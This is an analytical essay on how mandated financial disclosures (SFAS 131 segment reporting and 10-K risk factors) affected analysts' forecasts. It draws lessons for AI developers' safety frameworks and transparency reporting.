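Berger and Hann (2003), in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*, used a requirement that companies with several segments restate at least two earlier years in the new format. Most companies adopted the standard for 1998, so their 1997 results exist in both original and restated form. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the rule because both describe the same company in the same year.

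To keep the comparison clean, Berger and Hann dropped a fifth of their initial sample because something besides the standard had altered the restated figures. Boeing, for example, had merged with McDonnell Douglas. The researchers also combined segments that differed only by geography. PepsiCo's restated accounts listed Frito-Lay and Pepsi-Cola separately for North America and the rest of the world, and Berger and Hann counted these four segments as two.

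The rule clearly produced more detailed disclosure. In the remaining sample of 2,999 companies, the share reporting more than one segment rose from 22% to 40%. About 23% reported more segments in the restated version, and under 2% reported fewer.

To see whether forecasts improved, Berger and Hann compared those that analysts made in the six months after a company's last old-style annual report with those made in the six months after its first new-style one. The errors below are percentages of the share price.

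| Forecast | Companies | Error before | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings, segments changed | 387 | 2.41 | 1.94 | −0.47 |
| Earnings, segments unchanged | 1,101 | 2.98 | 3.26 | +0.28 |
| Revenue, segments changed | 174 | 11.34 | 11.82 | +0.48 |
| Revenue, segments unchanged | 484 | 10.79 | 12.94 | +2.15 |

Earnings forecasts improved for the companies whose segments changed and got worse for the others, a difference of 0.75 percentage points. After adjusting for company size, the number of analysts, share-price volatility, losses and several other factors, Berger and Hann estimated the improvement at 0.91 points, or about 46 cents of earnings per share for a company with a $50 share price. That is more than a third of the initial forecast error for the companies whose segments changed, which would be a large gain from a change in reporting rules.

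The estimate's t-statistic of 2.13 implies a 95% range of roughly 0.07 to 1.75 points, so the true gain could be trivial or very large. More than a third of the 0.75-point difference comes from worse forecasts for the unchanged companies. That part counts as a benefit of disclosure only if forecasts for the changed companies would have worsened equally without the reform. Still, the 0.47-point drop for the changed companies is statistically significant on its own.

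Errors in revenue forecasts grew less for companies that changed their segment reporting than for those that did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Berger and Hann had revenue forecasts for fewer than half as many companies as earnings forecasts, which made a modest effect harder to detect.

### What analysts already knew

The revenue result may also have been weak because analysts already knew much of what the companies were about to publish. Berger and Hann tested this with a mechanical forecast, a formula that increases each segment's revenue by the growth forecast for its industry and adds up the results. If a company reports $100 million of revenue in one industry that is expected to grow by 5%, the formula gives $105 million. If the restated accounts show $60 million in an industry expected to grow by 2% and $40 million in one expected to grow by 15%, the formula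 gives $61.2 million plus $46 million, or $107.2 million. For earnings, the formula multiplies each segment's forecast revenue by its latest profit margin.

The difference between the formula's forecasts using the old and restated data measures how much the restated data should change someone's expectations. Berger and Hann compared both forecasts with those analysts had made before the restated data came out. The forecast using restated data explained analysts' earnings forecasts as well as the old one did, and their revenue forecasts slightly better (78% of the variation compared with 76%). Companies' public filings had revealed little of the new data, so Berger and Hann concluded that analysts had learned part of it mainly through their own research.

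This is weaker evidence for earnings than for revenue. Both versions of the formula draw on the same company's results, so forecasts from an analyst who knew only the old figures would still somewhat resemble the new version. The unpublished data did better only for revenue. That fits the pattern in the analysts' accuracy, since they would have had less to gain from segment revenue they already knew than from segment profits, which each company calculates differently and outsiders find harder to reconstruct.

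Investors seem to have been missing information too. Berger and Hann calculated the return on a hypothetical portfolio that bought shares in companies whose revenue and earnings forecasts both rose when based on the restated data, and bet against companies whose forecasts both fell. Over the 12 months beginning after the last old-style annual report, it would have earned 14% more than comparable shares. The restated data were not yet public, so no outsider could have built this portfolio at the time, but the return suggests that share prices did not fully reflect the data. Nearly all of the return came from the bets against companies, so investors had mostly been missing bad news. In a study of insider trading, Godigbe found that SFAS 131 reduced company insiders' advantage over outside investors.

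The formula can also be used to test directly whether finer data improve a forecast when nothing else about the forecaster changes. Among companies that reported more segments, the average error in revenue forecasts fell slightly with finer data, from 35.6% to 33.7% of the share price, a result just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But finer data made earnings forecasts worse, raising the average error from 9.19% to 9.42% across all companies and from 7.53% to 8.90% among those that reported more segments.

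Berger and Hann suggest that the missing definition of segment profit might explain this. If a company leaves some head-office costs out of its segments' profits, or divides shared costs between segments arbitrarily, a formula that uses the reported margins unadjusted will produce a distorted forecast. Analysts can read the footnotes, ask the company questions and adjust for the distortion. That may be why their earnings forecasts improved while the formula's forecasts got worse. But analysts also had another year's news, and the study does not show how they used the data.

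### A shared error in the average forecast

Botosan and Stanford (2005), in *Managers' motives to withhold segment disclosures*, came to a less favourable conclusion about the same reform. They studied only companies that had reported a single segment under the old standard and several under the new one, where they reasoned that analysts had the most to gain. These companies had been hiding profitable segments that operated in less competitive industries than their main business. Botosan and Stanford found no sign that they were concealing poor performance. Hiding the profitable segments had made the companies look worse than their competitors when they were not.

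Botosan and Stanford found that analysts relied more on public data after the reform. They also found weak evidence that analysts' overall uncertainty and the squared error of their average forecast rose slightly, the opposite of the improvement that Berger and Hann reported.

*Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) helps explain how more public information could make the average forecast worse. Its method separates the errors that all analysts share from those specific to each analyst. An error in public information affects every forecast, so it remains in the average without making analysts disagree. Errors in analysts' private information create disagreement but mostly cancel out in the average.

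Researchers can therefore work out both kinds of error from three things they can observe: the number of analysts N, the variance of their forecasts D, and the squared error of their average forecast SE. (Strictly, D and SE are expected values, which researchers have to estimate from actual forecasts.) Overall uncertainty V, meaning the expected squared error of a typical analyst's own forecast, is

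V = (1 − 1/N) × D + SE

The share of that uncertainty that analysts have in common, which Barron and colleagues call consensus, is

ρ = (SE − D/N) / V

If all analysts have equally good private information, the precision of their public information h and of their private information s are

h = (SE − D/N) / V² and s = D / V²

Suppose ten analysts follow a company, and a new disclosure makes public information more precise but leads them to do less research of their own.

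| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of public information | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Precision of private information | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Squared error of a typical analyst | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance between analysts | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Squared error of the average forecast | 0.275 | 0.39 |

Each analyst is as accurate as before, but the average forecast is considerably worse because the analysts' errors no longer cancel as well. The average could get worse even if every analyst improved. With a public precision of 1.7 and a private precision of 0.5, a typical analyst's squared error would fall to 0.45, but the average forecast's would rise from 0.275 to 0.36. The new disclosure would then help someone who follows a single analyst but hurt someone who averages ten.

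The method assumes that analysts report their best estimates, but they may bias their forecasts to please the companies they cover. It also does not settle which study is right, because Berger and Hann measured the error of the average forecast too and found that it fell. Differences in the samples probably do not fully explain the conflicting results, since about four-fifths of the companies that added segments in Berger and Hann's full sample had also previously reported only one segment.

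The difference in how the two studies measured errors may matter more. Botosan and Stanford squared them, while Berger and Hann used their absolute size. If the errors for two companies change from 2 and 2 to 0.5 and 3, the average absolute error falls from 2 to 1.75, but the average squared error rises from 4 to about 4.6. More detail could have improved many forecasts a little while making a few much worse. The evidence for an improvement is still somewhat stronger, since Botosan and Stanford call their own finding of higher error weak. Berger and Hann also cite a 2001 study by Venkataraman, which found that forecast accuracy and the precision of analysts' common information increased more at companies that changed their segments than at others.

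### Reforms before and after 1997

An earlier American rule had a clearer benefit. In 1971 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to require companies to report earnings by line of business. *Segment Earnings Disclosure and the Ability of Security Analysts to Forecast Earnings Per Share* (Baldwin, 1984) compared the accuracy of analysts' forecasts before and after the rule for diversified companies that had never published segment earnings, diversified companies that had already done so voluntarily, and single-segment companies.

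Forecasts became more accurate for all three groups, so something besides the rule must have been helping analysts at the time. But accuracy improved most for the companies disclosing segment earnings for the first time. The voluntary disclosers are a better comparison group than most because they were also diversified and differed mainly in having already published the information. The result applies to companies going from no segment earnings disclosure to some, which may help analysts more than a later refinement would.

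In Australia, reforms similar to SFAS 131 produced no measurable improvement in analysts' forecasts. The country moved toward the management approach in two stages, with the international standard IAS 14R in 2002 and its successor, IFRS 8, in 2009. Bugeja, Czernkowski and Moran (2015), in *The Impact of the Management Approach on Segment Reporting*, studied 1,241 listed companies that adopted IAS 14R and 1,617 that adopted IFRS 8. Companies reported more segments under each new standard, but the properties of analysts' forecasts did not change as a result, and no more analysts followed the companies.

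Part of the explanation may be that companies gave less information about each segment, even though disclosure became more detailed in another respect. IFRS 8 gave them more choice over which figures to include, such as a segment's assets or depreciation, and they dropped some, especially if they had many profitable segments. This can't explain why the 2002 reform also failed to improve forecasts, though, since the reduction that Bugeja and colleagues reported came with IFRS 8.

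In their conference paper *The Shortcomings of Segment Reporting and their Impact on Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, Gutsche and Rif (2018) note that André, Filip and Moldovan (2016) also documented a loss of detail within segments under IFRS 8. Gutsche and Rif studied diversified American companies from 2009 to 2016, well after the switch to SFAS 131. They found that analysts made smaller errors for companies whose revenue was concentrated in a few segments, and they take this as evidence against breaking results down exhaustively.

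That conclusion goes further than a correlation can support. A company with six evenly sized businesses probably has less predictable earnings than one with a single dominant business, regardless of how each reports them. Gutsche and Rif obtained similar results when they compared each company with itself over time. This removes permanent differences between companies, but a company that expands into new industries still becomes more complicated as its list of segments grows. More relevant to disclosure, they also found that analysts' errors were larger when the return on equity calculated from a company's segments differed more from the return for the whole company. A breakdown that does not add up to a reliable total may be of little use to forecasters, or it may be a sign that the company is hard to understand.

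SFAS 131 also let companies that defined their segments by product stop publishing earnings by region, so researchers could test whether less disclosure made forecasts worse. *The Impact of Nondisclosure of Geographic Segment Earnings on Earnings Predictability* (Hope, Thomas and Winterbotham) examined 688 multinationals that had previously published these figures, 509 of which stopped. The average forecast error rose from 1.5% to 2.4% of the share price for the companies that stopped, and from 1.6% to 2.3% for those that continued. After adjusting for other differences, the error rose 0.13 points more for the companies that stopped, which was not statistically significant. Analysts did not disagree more about these companies either.

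The loss may have been small because these companies still had to publish sales and long-lived assets by region, and many had begun reporting more regions or more lines of business. Hope and colleagues also caution that analysts might have replaced the missing figures through private research. Their estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a noticeable drop in accuracy. A rough calculation from the two groups' standard errors gives a 95% range of about −0.4 to +0.7 points.

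Analysts may also have trouble using segments that don't correspond to industries. According to the 2026 conference paper *Relative forecast accuracy in the presence of diversification*, which covers American companies from 2001 to 2024, analysts are more likely to forecast better than a company's management when industry conditions drive more of its earnings. But their industry knowledge mainly helps them with companies that have one segment or a few dominant ones. If a company's segments follow its internal organization, an analyst who knows the steel industry well might not be able to tell which figures relate to steel.

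These studies suggest that more detailed disclosure is most likely to help when it gives analysts information they lack and can compare. The 1971 rule did both. SFAS 131 gave analysts figures they had only partly worked out for themselves, but it made those figures less comparable, so its benefits are less certain. The international reforms increased the number of segments without a detectable improvement in forecasts, so adding categories to a report may not be enough by itself to improve them.

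### Discretion and enforcement

Companies have also left out much of what SFAS 131 appears to require. Cheng and Wang, in *Hidden Figures*, checked the reports of diversified American companies from 2000 to 2020 for 17 items on the standard's list. On average, companies omitted a given item about half the time. They left out a segment's total assets 20.5% of the time and its capital spending 30.7%, and they omitted most of the figures on interest and tax.

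A company can omit some items without violating the standard. Apart from revenue and profit, it has to publish an item only if its chief operating decision maker, usually the chief executive, regularly reviews or receives it. A company could therefore avoid publishing a figure by keeping it out of the reports it prepares for that person. Christine Botosan, who co-wrote the 2005 study and later joined the FASB, raised this concern when she dissented from a recent update to the standard.

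The omissions appear to matter to outsiders. The share prices of diversified companies that omitted the most items took longer to respond to industry-wide news than those of specialized companies in the same industries. A hypothetical trading strategy based on this delay would have earned an abnormal return of about 1% a month. Analysts also disagreed more about companies that left out more. But Cheng and Wang found no such delay where managers were especially able, corporate governance was strong, or the company had little to fear from competitors. In those cases, probably nobody needed the missing items. The study measures prices and disagreement, so it does not establish how much the omissions reduced forecast accuracy.

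Evidence from other countries also suggests that enforcement matters. Ole-Kristian Hope compared 22 countries in a 2003 study, *Disclosure Practices, Enforcement of Accounting Standards, and Analysts' Forecast Accuracy*. Analysts forecast earnings more accurately for companies that disclosed more in their annual reports, and also in countries with stronger enforcement. Enforcement made more difference where the rules gave companies more choice between accounting methods. Countries with strong enforcement also differ from others in ways such as their courts and economic stability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of enforcement. But it makes sense that flexible rules would depend more on someone checking how companies apply them.

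American regulators have been tightening the rules in response to complaints like these. KPMG's *Handbook segment reporting* says that SEC staff have worried for years that companies disclose too few segments and omit required information. In 2023 the FASB updated its rules to require companies to disclose each segment's significant expenses and to report more about segments during the year. According to Deloitte's *On the Radar*, the update applied to calendar-year companies' annual reports for 2024 and to their quarterly reports from the first quarter of 2025.

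The evidence on this update so far is about compliance. *Segment reporting tops the SEC's agenda for the first time*, published by the software company Ideagen, reports that segments came up in 37% of the SEC's 2025 conversations with the largest category of listed companies. Many businesses were still working out which expenses counted as "significant". The first annual reports under the update appeared in early 2025, so researchers have had little more than a year of outcomes to judge forecasts against. The update also keeps the management approach, so companies can still leave out expenses their top managers do not regularly see.

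The FASB has since issued another rule, which requires companies to break down large expense categories such as the cost of goods sold. Blann and Moon (2025), in *Income Statement Expense Disaggregation*, describe a familiar disagreement over it. Supporters expect more useful accounts, while opponents expect high costs for little value.

AI developers have at least as much discretion over their risk summaries and safety frameworks as these companies have over their segments. A management approach to AI disclosure would require a developer to publish the test results and compute figures that its own leadership uses to decide whether to release a model. This would probably be more informative than a generic summary, and the developer would already have the data. But it would reveal nothing about dangers the leadership did not examine, and it could give a developer a reason to keep certain results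 from its leadership. A fixed list of tests would avoid that problem and make developers easier to compare, but it might miss what matters most about a particular model.

### From earnings to AI risk

Earnings forecasting is in some ways an unusually favourable case for more detailed disclosure. Companies announce their earnings every quarter, and auditors check the yearly figures. Accounting rules define the outcome in advance, so analysts rarely have to argue about whose forecast was right. They can also learn from their errors which figures to trust. Forecasters of AI capabilities get some of this feedback when developers publish test results, though developers may change the tests from one model to the next. Forecasters of AI incidents will get less feedback, and forecasters of AI catastrophes will get almost none.

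The parts of a company's accounts also have a known relationship to the total. Earnings are the sum of the segments' profits minus shared costs, and SFAS 131 requires companies to reconcile the segment figures with the audited total. A breakdown of AI compute has the same structure, but outsiders have no audited total to check it against. Risk has no such structure. A model's cyber and biology scores can't be added to get the probability of a disaster. How dangerous a capability is depends partly on safeguards and on what attackers choose to do, so a forecaster might predict every published figure correctly and still misjudge the risk.

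The small number of frontier developers would make any effect hard to measure. Berger and Hann needed 1,488 companies to detect an improvement in earnings forecasts, and the result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. If a similar study had ten companies with equally variable errors, its standard error would be about 12 times as large. To be detectable, the improvement would then have to exceed 10% of the share price, four times the changed companies' entire initial error. Researchers could ask many questions about each developer, but the answers would be related, since one unexpectedly capable model can make dozens of forecasts wrong.

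A new AI law might not leave a comparison group either. The same few developers would fall under it, and each would probably publish one report for the whole country, so their disclosures would all change together. A change in forecast accuracy after the law could then reflect a calmer or more surprising year in AI. Researchers might copy Baldwin's approach and compare developers that already published detailed results voluntarily with those that did not, but with so few developers, this would be closer to a set of case studies than to a statistical test.

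AI disclosure could help more than financial disclosure did. Berger and Hann's analysts were professionals who had already worked out part of the missing information, which limited what they could gain. Most outsiders who follow AI start with much less, so they are perhaps more like analysts before 1971, when many diversified companies published no segment earnings. But outsiders who know less may also be less able to spot a misleading category or adjust for an odd definition. Berger and Hann's analysts may have made such corrections, which the mechanical formula could not.

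Disclosure can also change the behaviour that people are trying to forecast. In Berger and Hann's study, companies whose restated accounts revealed larger transfers of money between segments later appeared to reduce those transfers. Part of the reduction may have been cosmetic, since managers had some discretion in assigning costs and revenue to segments. If publishing detailed incident reports led an AI developer to restrict a risky internal use of its models, the public would benefit even if forecasts did not improve. Forecasters who relied on the developer's past record might do worse for a while, because they would expect incidents that the new restrictions prevented.

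Lawmakers could easily copy SFAS 131's requirement to restate earlier years. If a new law made developers reissue their reports on a few existing models in the more detailed format, researchers would have two descriptions of each model as of the same date. They could then do what Berger and Hann did, applying the same forecasting formula to both and comparing the predictions with what happened next. Using a formula would avoid relying on forecasters who already knew the outcome.

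## Boilerplate in mandated risk disclosures

AI developers' safety documents are mostly prose about harms that may never happen, unlike segment accounts, which consist of numbers with an audited total. Their closest parallel in accounting is the risk-factor section (Item 1A) of Form 10-K, the annual report that listed American companies file. Since December 2005, the SEC has required companies to describe in this section the most significant factors that make them "speculative or risky". Previously, they had to do this only when they registered shares for a public offering.

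The rule requires companies to describe their risks but not to give probabilities or amounts, so companies largely decide how specific to be, as AI developers do in their risk summaries. Critics say much of the result is boilerplate, standard wording that could appear unchanged in another company's report. The SEC tells companies to avoid this and sometimes objects when they don't. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) gives the example of Eagle Materials, a building-materials company. In its report for 2009, the company warned that economic and market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC reviewer called the warning "too broad and generic" and wrote that he could not see why the risk was unique to the company.

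### Evidence that the warnings contain information

Risk-factor sections do contain some information, despite the complaints about boilerplate. Hope, Hu and Lu review two earlier studies that measured how much companies wrote about risk. Campbell and colleagues (2014) counted words from a list of risk-related terms. Companies that used more of them later had more volatile share prices, even after the researchers allowed for past volatility. Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences containing words that express uncertainty. When a company included more of these sentences than the year before, investors traded more of its shares around the filing date, and its share price was more volatile afterwards.

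These results have two possible explanations. Companies may have known about real dangers and written more about them, or the longer warnings may have unsettled investors and caused some of the volatility. Only the first would help someone forecast accidents. A 2017 working paper by Gaulin is more relevant because it looked at bad events themselves. It found that risk-factor sections can predict adverse events at particular companies, according to Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*

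The amount of text is a crude measure, since a company can write a great deal without naming anything. Hope, Hu and Lu therefore measured how specific the text was. They used software that recognizes the names of people, places and organizations, as well as percentages, sums of money, times and dates. A section's score is

Specificity = number of specific names and figures / total number of words

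One measure of specificity divides the number of specific items in a text, such as names, dates and percentages, by the number of words. If an AI developer wrote, "Our safeguards may sometimes fail to stop some misuse attempts," the sentence would score 0 because it contains no specific items. "In May 2026 our misuse filter missed 3% of attacks" would score 0.2 because it contains a date and a percentage in ten words. The average for 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011 was 0.054, or about five specific items per 100 words. The risk-factor section was less specific than the rest of the report.

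The measure captures part of what readers mean by "specific". When accounting students rated 94 of the sections by hand, their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores. But the software doesn't measure whether a detail matters. "On 5 May 2026 in San Francisco our board reaffirmed its commitment to safety" would score 0.14, more than twice the average, even though it contains nothing useful to a forecaster. The measure works for research partly because companies were not trying to score well on it.

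Share prices moved more, up or down, in the three days around the filing of a report when its risk section was more specific. The effect was small. A typical increase in specificity (one standard deviation) added 0.08 percentage points to an average movement of 4%. Hope, Hu and Lu also checked whether the companies that wrote specifically were those whose shares had always reacted strongly to annual reports. They compared each company's 2006 specificity score with its share-price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the rule existed, and found no relationship.

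Dates and sums of money had the clearest relationship with price movements, while the names of people, places and organizations had no statistically significant relationship on their own.

### Analysts' best and worst cases

Hope, Hu and Lu also ran a test that comes closer to forecasting. Since 2007, Morgan Stanley has required its share analysts to publish three valuations of a company for a year ahead: a base case, an optimistic "bull" case and a pessimistic "bear" case. The spread, which is the gap between the bull and bear cases divided by the base case, measures how uncertain the analyst is. For example, if a share costs $100 and the analyst's base, bull and bear cases are $100, $130 and $80, the spread is 50%. If the share costs $125 a year later, the base case was off by 25 percentage points.

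Analysts who understand companies' risks should give wider spreads to the companies whose prices later end up further from the base case. A 2015 study by Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan found that Morgan Stanley's analysts did this on average. Hope, Hu and Lu examined whether this depended on what companies disclosed. They collected 627 sets of valuations from 2007 to 2011, 260 for companies whose disclosures were in the most specific fifth and 367 for companies whose disclosures were in the least specific fifth.

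Across both groups, when an analyst's spread was 10 percentage points wider, the price tended to end up about 1.1 points further from the base case. But when Hope, Hu and Lu separated the groups, they found a reliable relationship only for companies with specific disclosures, not for those with vague ones.

This is evidence that specific disclosure helps people judge how uncertain to be, which is valuable in AI forecasting. An outsider who can't predict how many incidents each of two developers will have might still learn which developer's number is harder to predict, and give a wider range for it.

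The evidence that the analysts' base cases were more accurate is weaker. Hope, Hu and Lu report smaller misses for companies with specific disclosures, but the coefficient they cite compares companies with a spread of zero. The average spread was 63%, so the coefficient does not establish that the average miss was smaller. The study also can't rule out that some businesses are both easier to describe specifically and easier to assess. For example, utilities, mining and transport companies wrote the most specific sections. The analysts also all worked for one bank, during a period that included the financial crisis.

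Vague wording can also hide important news. Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023), in *Risk Factor Disclosures*, studied companies that updated their risk factors in quarterly reports. These companies' shares later performed worse than those of companies without updates, so investors had not fully reacted when the reports came out. Most of the delayed reaction came from updates that were important but less specific about how the risk would affect the business, so more frequent reporting did not make up for the missing detail. Analysts underreacted to the same updates.

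### Longer sections and copied warnings

Hope, Hu and Lu found that from 2006 to 2011, the number of specific names and figures in companies' risk-factor sections rose, but the total number of words rose faster, so the sections became less specific for their length. A later study, summarized in Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*, found that companies described common risks such as competition and regulation in generic terms. Specific statements about how they were reducing a risk were often only a few words or a sentence among much vaguer text.

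Investors may have responded by paying less attention. Cazier and colleagues report that Beatty, Cheng and Zhang found a weaker market reaction to unexpected risk-factor disclosures after the financial crisis than before it.

The Covid-19 pandemic gave companies a new risk to describe, and they copied one another. Law professors Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard examined the pandemic warnings that 3,000 companies filed from 2020 through 2023. According to *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, the law firm Allen Matkins' commentary on the study, they found "follow the leader" copying of the first disclosures and considerable boilerplate. The pandemic affected airlines, hospitals and software companies very differently, so companies had plenty of individual detail to report.

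In 2020 the SEC tried to make risk factor sections shorter and less generic. It told companies to describe "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, to put generic risks at the end under their own heading, and to add a summary of up to two pages if the section exceeded 15 pages. *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (2021), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the first review of the results by the consulting firm Deloitte and a University of Southern California institute, which covered 439 S&P 500 companies. *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023), a summary of their third review, reports that the sections kept growing after the reform and stabilized only in 2023. The summary requirement apparently did not give companies enough reason to shorten them.

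Companies also keep adding new subjects to the list. By 2024, 20% of these large companies disclosed three or more AI-related risks, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024).

### Why vague warnings are safer for companies

American securities law gives companies a reason to write this way. The safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a company from some shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if it gave "meaningful" warnings alongside them. The congressional report on the act states that boilerplate does not qualify, but the act does not define "meaningful", so judges have to decide which warnings qualify.

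Cazier and colleagues examined 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which a judge ruled on whether a company's warnings were adequate. Judges were less likely to find the warnings inadequate if the risk-factor section was longer or less specific. Going from a fairly short section (25th percentile) to a fairly long one (75th) lowered the probability of an unfavourable ruling by 7.6%, and going from a fairly specific section to a fairly vague one lowered it by 13.7%.

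The judges' written opinions help explain the pattern. When judges found warnings inadequate, their most common reason was that the company had left out a material risk. A long list makes such an omission less likely, and a general warning covers more of what could go wrong than a specific one. In a case against Motorola, the judge noted with approval that the company's risk factors extended "beyond eight pages".

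The SEC seems less likely to criticize a risk factor section when its boilerplate is standard for the company's industry. Cazier and colleagues measured standardization by counting the words in sentences that relied on three-word phrases common in the industry. A section can be standardized without being vague, and the two measures had a correlation of only 22%. Among 33,725 annual reports, about 5% drew an SEC letter criticizing the risk factors. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of standardization lowered the probability of a letter by only about 0.5%. Resembling companies in other industries made no difference.

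This may be because SEC staff specialize by industry and compare each report with similar ones, so a warning that resembles others in its industry looks normal. When the staff write to companies, they often ask for more specific language, but they also encourage longer disclosures. In a sample of 200 letters, they asked companies to add a risk factor 57 times and to remove one only seven times.

Companies appear to learn from these outcomes. In the 2021 version of their study, Cazier and colleagues found that other companies in an industry borrowed a warning more often after a judge accepted it, and that court rulings led those companies to lengthen their own sections. Accounting firms help spread the wording. A director at one of the four largest firms told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of risk factors and SEC letters, which it uses to help clients write their risk factors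 and to estimate how likely they are to receive a letter.

These correlations don't prove that vagueness caused the favourable rulings. Companies with vaguer sections may have written better warnings in other respects, and the court sample includes only companies that shareholders had sued. Vagueness can also provoke a lawsuit. Hope, Hu and Lu note that shareholders sued the online furniture retailer Wayfair in 2015 for discussing competition without naming its competitor Overstock. Still, the results explain why companies would keep writing text that investors and regulators both say they dislike.

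The same incentive removes most of a warning's value to a forecaster, because even a true warning barely distinguishes one developer from another if almost all of them publish it. Suppose 10% of AI developers will have a serious security breach next year. If 95% of the developers that will have a breach publish a general warning about security, and so do 90% of the others, the warning raises the probability of a breach only from 10% to 10.5%. Now suppose that 40% of the developers that will have a breach report a specific earlier intrusion, compared with 5% of the others. Such a report raises the probability to 47%. If developers must report any intrusion, the absence of a report also lowers the probability to 6.6%.

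### Vague commitments in AI safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks contain promises as well as warnings, and vague promises are harder to break. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A developer would be much less likely to violate its framework by saying it "may consider" pausing training when a model reaches a defined test score than by promising to pause.

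Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI risk management. They used 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted areas. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones. One of two researchers scored each criterion first, and two more reviewed the results for consistency.

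The median score was 18%. The table gives the scores of the five companies that Stelling and colleagues considered the leaders in model capabilities. The "best of each" row combines the highest score any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
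| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best of each | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would score three times the median, so companies could make much stronger commitments by copying one another. In risk-factor sections, by contrast, they have mostly copied safe language. Copying would help least with risk analysis, where even the best commitments were weak.

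The missing details are often the ones a forecaster would need. No company stated the highest probability it would accept for a given level of harm. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and many used undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". None scored above 10% on numerical targets for a released model's safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attacks.

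One of the few exceptions was OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its framework set this at an improvement comparable to a new generation of models, achieved in a fifth of the time such an improvement took in 2024 and sustained for several months. Forecasters could turn this into a question, though people might disagree about what counts as a generation. Google DeepMind's framework became less specific. An earlier version referred to accelerating progress substantially from 2020–2024 rates and gave doubling as an example, but the next version referred only to "historical rates".

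xAI's framework shows why a company might avoid numeric thresholds. The draft included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber tests. In August, xAI published a final version that removed the thresholds and replaced several commitments with statements about what the company "may" do. The timing doesn't establish why xAI removed the thresholds, but outsiders could no longer use them to judge the next model.

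Other details do little to help forecasters. Amazon earned 74% for its measures against model theft, the highest score in that category, partly by naming the encryption standards it uses. Naming them would also raise its score on Hope, Hu and Lu's measure. The names may reassure a security engineer, but a forecaster would learn more from how often outside testers had broken in.

A company can get a low score because its framework is vague, because it lacks a practice, or because it has one and chose not to describe it. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a high standard. They graded what companies promised without checking whether they did it or judging whether the promised processes were any good. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. Another rating organization, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because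 it considered evidence beyond the frameworks.

Some of the frameworks have since changed. In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its framework that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and published a long explanation. A weaker promise with a stated reason may be more useful to a forecaster than a stronger one the company quietly stops following, because the explanation helps predict what the company will do.

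### Transparency scores and the first filings in California

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies behind major general-purpose models on 100 indicators that cover more than safety, from the data they use for training to the effects of their products. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies for the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They asked companies to submit reports on their own practices and gathered information themselves for six that did not.

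The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. Companies that write their risk factors to resemble those of others in their industry may have a similar motive.

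Part of the decline reflects changes in the index. The 2025 edition added companies and was the first to revise the original indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Among companies in both editions, whose scores the additions don't affect, Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five, Google six, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. The revised indicators could explain some of these losses, but probably not why Meta lost so much more than Amazon. Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had published before.

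Developers published a lot about their tests. Wan and colleagues found that the most important models usually undergo a wide range of evaluations, but that companies often disclose too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. A document can therefore contain enough names and numbers to rate as specific on a word count, but omit what readers need to interpret them.

It is too early to tell how California's law will affect these patterns. The November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues does not score the first filings. In one discouraging early sign, Stelling and colleagues found Anthropic's existing voluntary policy more comprehensive than the separate compliance framework it published in December 2025, so they scored the voluntary policy instead. One company is too little evidence to conclude that legal duties produce thinner documents. Researchers could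 check by applying the same 65 criteria to every developer's filings under the law and comparing the results with the earlier scores.

### Remedies for boilerplate

The risk-factor studies offer the most support for requiring numbers. In Hope, Hu and Lu's study, investors responded most to dates and sums of money. Cazier and colleagues attribute the legal advantage of vagueness mainly to leaving out names of people, places and organizations. If both results carry over to AI, a developer could publish many of the most informative details without much more legal risk. But the results come from different samples, and an AI developer might worry more about a damaging number than a listed company would.

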